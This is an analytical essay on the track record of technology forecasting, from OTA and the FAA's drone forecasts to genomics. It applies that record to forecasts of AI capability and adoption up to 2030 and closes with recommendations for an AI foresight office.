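A published forecast can change what it predicts. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) describes how foresight is meant to help officials, researchers and firms develop a shared picture of the future, then each make decisions that fit it, together creating a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A recent Joint Research Centre report on methods for public funders likewise treats spotting and shaping new technologies as parts of the same job.

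The effect can be written as a simple equation. Suppose that 20% of households would buy a device if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add half a point:

outcome = 20 + 0.5 × forecast

A forecast can change how many people use a technology. If 20% would use it without a forecast, and each point forecast adds half a point of use, a forecaster who ignores this effect would predict 20%, and the result would be 30%. A forecast of 60% would lead to 50%, and only a forecast of 40% would come true. A warning can reduce use instead. If 30% of people would use a risky product, and regulators prevent half a point of use for every point forecast, then a forecast of 30% leads to 15%. A scorer would mark it wrong by a factor of two, though it correctly described what would have happened without it.

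The evidence suggests that the effect is usually much smaller than one half. Britain's science ministry claimed to have greatly influenced the research councils, citing the share of their budgets that went to foresight priorities. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology concluded that most of this spending would probably have happened anyway. Funding or regulating a technology doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The US National Institutes of Health paid developers to build cheaper sequencing machines, yet by its own figures the $1,000 genome came late. The FAA wrote the rules that opened the market for commercial drones and still misjudged sales.

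Governments do better at forecasting their own decisions. IPTS was right that European states would put biometrics in passports, because ministers had already agreed to it. The FAA was right about its own limits on drone flights. Such forecasts are closer to announcements, and are a poor guide to whether people will want the technology in private life. Even announced plans can be delayed, as the EU's border system was.

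### How OTA worked, and why it closed

Congress created OTA in 1972 because its members had to judge technical programmes using information from the agencies that wanted to run them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the safeguards in the law. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set policy and appointed the director. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves, the senior minority member or a majority of the committee, and the board or the director could also start them.

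OTA was limited to 143 staff for most of its last decade and relied heavily on contractors. Its reports described what a technology might do but didn't recommend a policy. OTA released them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* It produced about 750 publications in total.

These rules protected OTA from commercial pressure and from any single party, but they didn't make its forecasts accurate. The 1982 mail study was badly wrong even though its writers had no product to sell. OTA also drew on the same small circle of experts as other forecasters, including people from the Institute for the Future.

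Critics in Congress said that OTA was slow and costly, that some of its reports were biased, that it served a narrow group of members, and above all that other agencies could do its work. The Congressional Research Service's summary of these complaints doesn't include failed forecasts. The complaint that OTA served a narrow group had some basis in the rules, because Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's creation until January 1995. Republicans then took control of both chambers and wanted to cut spending. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because an agency that only supplied objective information looked replaceable. That is plausible, but a new majority looking for savings might have closed a more outspoken office even sooner.

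Congress stopped funding OTA, which had received $21.3 million in its last full year, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. The law that created it remains in force. Members have tried several times to revive it, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. GAO, Congress's auditor, has taken over part of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

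The closure also meant that OTA could not check its mail forecast, which was for 2000. Similarly, the Human Genetics Commission closed in 2012, but its forecast about newborn profiling ran to 2025. Outsiders have to check forecasts that extend beyond the life of the institution that made them.

### Revision and scoring

Scheduled revision makes someone responsible for noticing errors. The FAA sharply cut its forecasts of hobby drone growth within two editions. OTA's analysts had no duty to revisit their mail forecast, although it was well off within three years. Among the agencies that Sylak-Glassman and colleagues studied, the Energy Information Administration updates its energy outlook every year, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality revised its reports on promising treatments every six months.

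Revising a forecast helps readers who use the latest edition, but it doesn't necessarily make a five-year forecast more accurate. The FAA's forecasts beat a simple continuation of past registrations in only some editions. Checking old projections against outcomes doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Energy Information Administration regularly publishes such comparisons, but it still underestimated solar power for years, partly because its main projection assumes current laws won't change.

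Most reviews of foresight programmes measured influence. Dunleavy and colleagues examined eight British projects through 50 interviews, a web survey, and searches of websites and the press. The unit that ran the projects paid for the review. About half of those surveyed agreed that the Foresight model worked well, and about one in ten disagreed. But most respondents were academics, and some researchers had found that Foresight work helped them win grants.

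The two most influential projects were on flooding and obesity. Civil servants said the flooding study was part of the reason the Treasury raised spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. Both projects finished just before the government published a major strategy on their subject, and both had a ministry ready to take them up. The projects closest to everyday technology, on online trust, intelligent transport and the radio spectrum, had moderate or low impact. The influence of the flooding and obesity projects doesn't show whether their pictures of the next 40 years or more were accurate, which nobody could have checked in 2008.

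The American interviews suggest one reason so few people check whether forecasts were right. Even in agencies that produced their own forecasts, staff used them to stay aware of developments and seldom based decisions directly on them. An official who never relied on a forecast date has little reason to check it later.

### Separating the institution from the technology

Fye and colleagues found government documents about as accurate as other publications, but their sample was so small that they could have missed a moderate difference. At first glance, the verdicts in the earlier sections suggest a larger difference. The table below counts the 14 forecasts with a verdict on route, separating those written for a parliament, or by a national academy or a public advisory commission, from the rest. Both the verdicts and the grouping are matters of judgement.

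| Forecasts | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments, academies, commissions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All others | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Parliaments, academies, commissions, without genomics | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All others, without genomics | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Most of the advisory bodies' advantage comes from genomics. A health service largely decides who gets a genetic test, so the test's spread is easier to foresee than a phone's. Both of the wrong genomics forecasts came from Collins. The eight forecasts outside genomics are too few to support a conclusion, and they come from different decades and have different time horizons.

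A fairer test would compare two institutions' forecasts of the same thing, made at the same time, and genomics offers two rough examples. The British government was more hopeful about newborn profiling than its own advisers, and a minister was more cautious about genomic medicine in the NHS than the House of Lords committee. The more cautious forecast was more accurate in both cases.

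## What does this record imply for foresight about AI?

In the two genomics comparisons, the more cautious forecaster was right. Caution is a less reliable guide to artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasters have overestimated some of its uses and underestimated others, sometimes in the same report.

### A city in 2030, as experts saw it in 2016

The best early test is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Seventeen specialists, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel every five years. The report is academic, though the panel wrote it partly for governments. The specialists asked how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030.

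The verdicts below are judgements, and those on claims dated 2030 are provisional.

| Claim in 2016 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless transport "will soon be commonplace" | Driverless taxis in some cities, for a tiny share of trips | Wrong about "soon" |
| Traffic jams and parking problems will become obsolete | No sign of it | Very unlikely by 2030 |
| Passenger drones will not be a common means of transport | They are not | Right so far |
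| Costly hardware will keep service robots to narrow jobs | Most home robots clean floors or mow lawns | Right so far |
| Robot arms may be useful in homes "perhaps around 2025" | First products on sale, few owners | Partly right |
| Software will sort and double-check scans but not replace radiologists | Hospitals use it this way | Right so far |
| Sequencing a patient's whole genome will become routine | Routine only for some patients | Very unlikely by 2030 |
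| AI will assist teachers but not replace them | Pupils use chatbots, and teachers still teach | Right so far |

The panel was boldest about transport. It thought driverless cars might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public, and repeated a forecast that people would widely adopt them by 2020. Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, was providing about 450,000 paid rides a week at the end of 2025. If 340 million Americans each make two trips a day, that is about one trip in 10,000. Waymo has opened in more cities since, but even ten times as many rides would be about one trip in 1,000.

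The panel was more accurate about how driverless cars would reach the public. It expected ride-hailing services to be a major force behind them, and most passengers do order the cars through an app. It also warned that people in partly automated cars would stop watching the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention.

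The panel was careful about home robots, perhaps because earlier hopes had failed. By 2016 people had bought 16 million Roomba vacuum cleaners, but hardly any other kind of household robot. The panel's guess about when home robots with arms would first be sold was close. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a small arm that lifts socks out of the way, and the robotics company 1X took orders for a $20,000 humanoid.

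In health, the panel's forecast about scans fits the products on the market. By 2025 American regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The forecast about genomes repeats the optimism of Collins's 1999 lecture.

The panel's largest error was to describe AI in 2030 as a set of separate products for separate sectors. It was right that no general-purpose AI existed in 2016 and that each application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". It also noticed that researchers were turning to systems that could hold a conversation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one general system could help with homework, code, letters and medical questions.

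This changed how AI reached education. The panel blamed schools' slow adoption on a lack of money and of evidence that the tools worked, and expected specialised tutoring software to spread as these problems eased. Instead, pupils started using chatbots without waiting for schools to buy them. In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers used AI chatbots and about three in ten used them daily.

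| AI100 forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Right | Cannot be scored | Wrong | Right | Cannot be scored |
| Home robots | Right | Right | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Health | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Education | Right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Wrong | Cannot be scored |

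The next panel compared the two reports but did not score the predictions. In *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) focused on scope and on harms, many of which they thought were no longer hypothetical.

Japan's surveys contain much older forecasts about AI. A 1992 topic on AI that mimics the brain had a forecast date of 2017. Judges gave it partial credit in 2009, and if they were right, the date was eight years too late. A stricter judge might have waited for the chatbots of late 2022, which would make the date five years too early. The topic's wording allows both readings.

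### Trying AI and using it every day

Official forecasters have also been too cautious. In 2024 the European Commission warned that, on current trends, only 17% of EU firms would use AI by 2030. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% already did in 2025. The Commission had underestimated both the extent and speed of adoption, the opposite of the error on driverless cars. Its forecast used surveys up to 2023, when 8% of firms used AI and ChatGPT was only months old. Trend forecasts have the best record on dates, but this one was based on a period when most firms had no AI product they wanted.

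Surveys now give very different figures for AI use, mainly because their questions differ. Eurostat counts people who have used generative AI tools (which produce text, images or code) in the past three months. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey working-age Americans about any use of such tools. The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work, and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms whether they use any form of AI.

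| Group | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU residents aged 16 to 74, 2025 | Used generative AI in the past three months (Eurostat) | 33% |
| Americans aged 18 to 64, August 2025 | Used generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | 55% |
| American employees, late 2025 | Used AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 46% |
| American employees, late 2025 | Used AI at work every day (Gallup) | 12% |
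| EU firms with ten or more staff, 2025 | Used at least one AI technology (Eurostat) | 20% |
| British firms, September 2025 | Used some form of AI (ONS) | 23% |

Gallup found that nearly four times as many American employees had used AI at work as used it daily. A 2020 forecast that "half of workers will use AI by 2025" would have been about right if it counted everyone who had used AI at work, but about four times too high if it counted only daily users.

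Measured AI use among firms depends just as much on how the question is worded. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17% within weeks. The FAA's drone forecasts had the same problem when the agency changed its definition of the fleet.

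None of these figures shows where adoption will level off. Eurostat's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. An S-curve through those two points that levels off at 100% reaches nearly three-quarters of firms in 2030, while one that levels off at 30% has almost reached that level by then. Which curve is right depends on whether the remaining firms have work that AI can do, and two years of survey data aren't enough to tell.

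### What governments publish now

Britain's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios. It wrote the first, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. It published the second, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026.

For the first set, the analysts chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They dropped those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five scenarios. The 2026 set uses the same method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption. The analysts scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The table shows three of the scores for four of the scenarios.

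| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and an arms race between the United States and China speeds up adoption.

The Government Office for Science says the scenarios are not predictions and does not assess how likely they are. As with the National Intelligence Council's scenarios for connected objects, the fairest test is whether the claims these scenarios share come true. In all four scenarios in the table, AI writes all or nearly all computer code by 2030, and robots that can adapt to the world around them remain uncommon outside industry. Anyone can check both claims in 2030. Outside the scenarios, the analysts expect a few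 companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. This forecast is more useful to a minister than the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete, because it shows which outcome the analysts think is more likely. It still needs a number, such as the combined market share of the three largest firms.

The adoption scores are hard to check because their definitions don't include percentages or refer to a survey. A score of 1 means regular use concentrated in certain tasks and sectors, and a score of 5 means AI is embedded in business and daily life, so two careful judges could disagree by a point or two about the same country in 2030.

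The set also lacks a scenario that combines very capable AI with slow adoption. The analysts generally assume that better systems will win more users, though they concede that law, regulation or organisational habits could prevent this. Genetic medicine improved but spread slowly. A health department that tests its plans only against these five scenarios would miss the outcome that its own history makes most plausible.

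The analysts also assume no new policy from the British government, which suits departments that want to test policies against each scenario. But the government will act before 2030, and nobody will then be able to tell whether a scenario failed because the analysts misjudged AI or because ministers changed the outcome.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also published a paper in 2026 on AI up to 2030. It presents four plausible paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. One of them will almost certainly happen, so the set can hardly be wrong. Japan's twelfth survey is easier to check because experts give a date for each topic, though the dates don't show how widely people will use the technology.

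### Will institutions or capabilities set the pace?

Two groups published opposing arguments on 10 November 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They start from this limit and ask how drug testing could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued for gradual change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

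The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

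Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8 = 1.74. The figure is rough, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

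Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a system will exist, and Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with when it will change how people live, so both groups could be right about the same year. A hypothetical medical use might need five years of technical progress and then six years of trials and approval. If AI progressed 1.7 times as fast, the technical stage would take 2.9 years, but the whole process would fall only from 11 years to 8.9. A use that needs no approval would arrive after 2.9 years instead of five.

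They would still disagree about whether very capable AI can shorten the six years. It could write the trial protocol, analyse the results, or help new firms replace slow ones, but it can't make patients' illnesses progress faster. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulations could replace some testing, though regulators would have to accept them.

Capability and use can grow at very different rates. The table converts recent figures for both into doubling times. The first two rows use numbers from the Government Office for Science, and the last uses Eurostat's.

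| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task AI can complete about half the time | 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | About 3 months |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025 | About 8 months |
| Share of EU firms using AI | 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 | About 21 months |

The units aren't comparable, and the software tasks are neater than most office work. Still, individuals took up AI much faster than firms, although both had access to the same products. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, firms may gain less than expected. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

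### What carries over from the earlier technologies

The older cases support Kapoor and colleagues wherever somebody other than the user has to agree to a technology's use. Managers delayed telecommuting for decades, and the need for trials, insurers' approval and doctors' time delayed genetic tests. AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor, decides welfare claims or teaches a class alone will probably face similar delays. Driverless taxis also fit this pattern, since Kapoor and colleagues consider them safer than human drivers and complain that people resist them anyway.

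The cases are less useful for foresight about AI where the user alone decides whether to adopt it. Fingerprint readers spread within three years, without any ministry's help, because they came with a phone that people wanted anyway. AI chatbots don't even require a new device, since they run on phones and computers that people already own. Viewtron's customers in the 1980s had to get a special terminal first. Chatbots can also let people bypass institutions, as when a pupil gets help with an essay without the school's involvement or a patient asks about a test result before the doctor calls. The AI100 panel missed this because it looked for AI inside schools and hospitals.

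The AI Futures Project's approach also has some support in the record. Several of its models extend numerical trends, the method that has ranked first for predicting dates, and it looks one or two years ahead, a much shorter horizon than in most foresight. But some of those trends are based on only months of data. The FAA extended a short series of drone registrations in 2018, and registrations then tripled.

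No earlier case helps us judge whether AI will speed up its own development. Sequencing machines didn't design their successors, and drones didn't write their own flight software. If AI does more and more of the research that improves it, forecasts based on steady trends will be too slow, and the older record will be a poor guide to when capabilities arrive. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will do this soon, because it does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer systems, so their doubt can be checked against new results.

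### Forecasters who mark their own work

The AI Futures Project has revised and graded its forecasts more openly than any government body in this comparison, except perhaps the FAA. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

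Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. If progress continued at either pace, the story's later events would be delayed. The story starts in April 2025, and AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 1.75 to 2.75 years after the start.

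- at 65% of the pace: 2.7 to 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029
- at 75% of the pace: 2.3 to 3.7 years, or mid-2027 to late 2028

The group's later forecasts moved unevenly. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, the speed-up they now believe has happened had a chance of under 4%.

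A good forecaster can have one surprise of that size, but it suggests that the August range was too narrow. The November forecast rests heavily on one new estimate, so it could move again. The group also wants companies to pause or slow down. If companies do so because of the forecast, the forecast will look wrong.

Outside panels have mostly underestimated the speed of AI's technical progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, collected forecasts from subject experts and from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Despite their records, the superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts on this question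 and on three AI test scores.

The institute's panels still expect much slower AI progress than the AI Futures Project does. In spring 2026 its median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that it happens this century, and its median superforecaster said 2047. The panels' past errors are a reason to move those dates earlier, though nobody can say by how much. The errors don't show that the panels also underestimate how quickly people adopt AI. One of the institute's forecasts will test that. In 2025 its median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That forecast gives a level, a year and a population, which few official reports on AI do.

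AI systems have become good forecasters. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI programs. Its *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which covers questions from May to August 2026, puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

The result applies to questions that have answers within months. It doesn't show that AI can forecast daily life in 2040, and researchers can't easily use old reports to test whether it can. If a model's training data covers Minitel and the iPhone, it includes how those forecasts turned out, so asking the model to forecast as if it were 1982 would test its memory as much as its judgement.

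### What an AI foresight office could do differently

A foresight office should give separate dates for when a system works, when people can buy it, and when a stated share of a named group uses it regularly. Japan's surveys nearly do this but leave out the share. For AI, the office should also define how often counts as regular use, because Gallup's figures for occasional and daily use differ by a factor of four.

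A foresight report on AI should also name the survey that will be used to check each forecast, and keep reporting results under the old definition after a better one is adopted. The FAA's change of definition in 2026 made a rising drone forecast look like a steep cut.

Foresight offices can keep using scenarios, but they should give each one a probability and put numbers on the claims that the scenarios share. With invented figures, an office could write, "In September 2030, 45% of British firms will tell the ONS that they use AI, and there is an 80% chance that the share will be between 30% and 65%." Where government policy could change the answer, the office should publish one figure for current policy and another for the policy under discussion. Readers in 2015 could have judged IPTS more easily if it had said how far biometrics would spread with and without the laws it recommended.

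For each use of AI, forecasters should list everyone who has to agree before it becomes ordinary and estimate how long each will take. Such a list would have distinguished fingerprint readers on phones from genetic risk tests. Every set of scenarios should include one in which the technology is excellent but institutions are slow, and one in which people bypass the institution.

The office should collect forecasts from AI specialists, outsiders and AI systems separately and average them before anybody meets to discuss them. It should also publish the spread of the forecasts so that readers can tell disagreement from shared doubt, which they couldn't do with RAND's "uncertain" ratings in 2006.

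Yearly revision is enough for most subjects, but the AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved sharply within three months, so an AI office needs a rule for revising early when a specified measure moves outside its expected range. It should score its old forecasts at their full horizon as well as one year ahead, because the FAA's small one-year errors hid much larger errors in new registrations. It should also deposit a copy of every forecast, and the test that will settle it, with a national archive or university in case the office closes before the forecast comes due, as OTA did.
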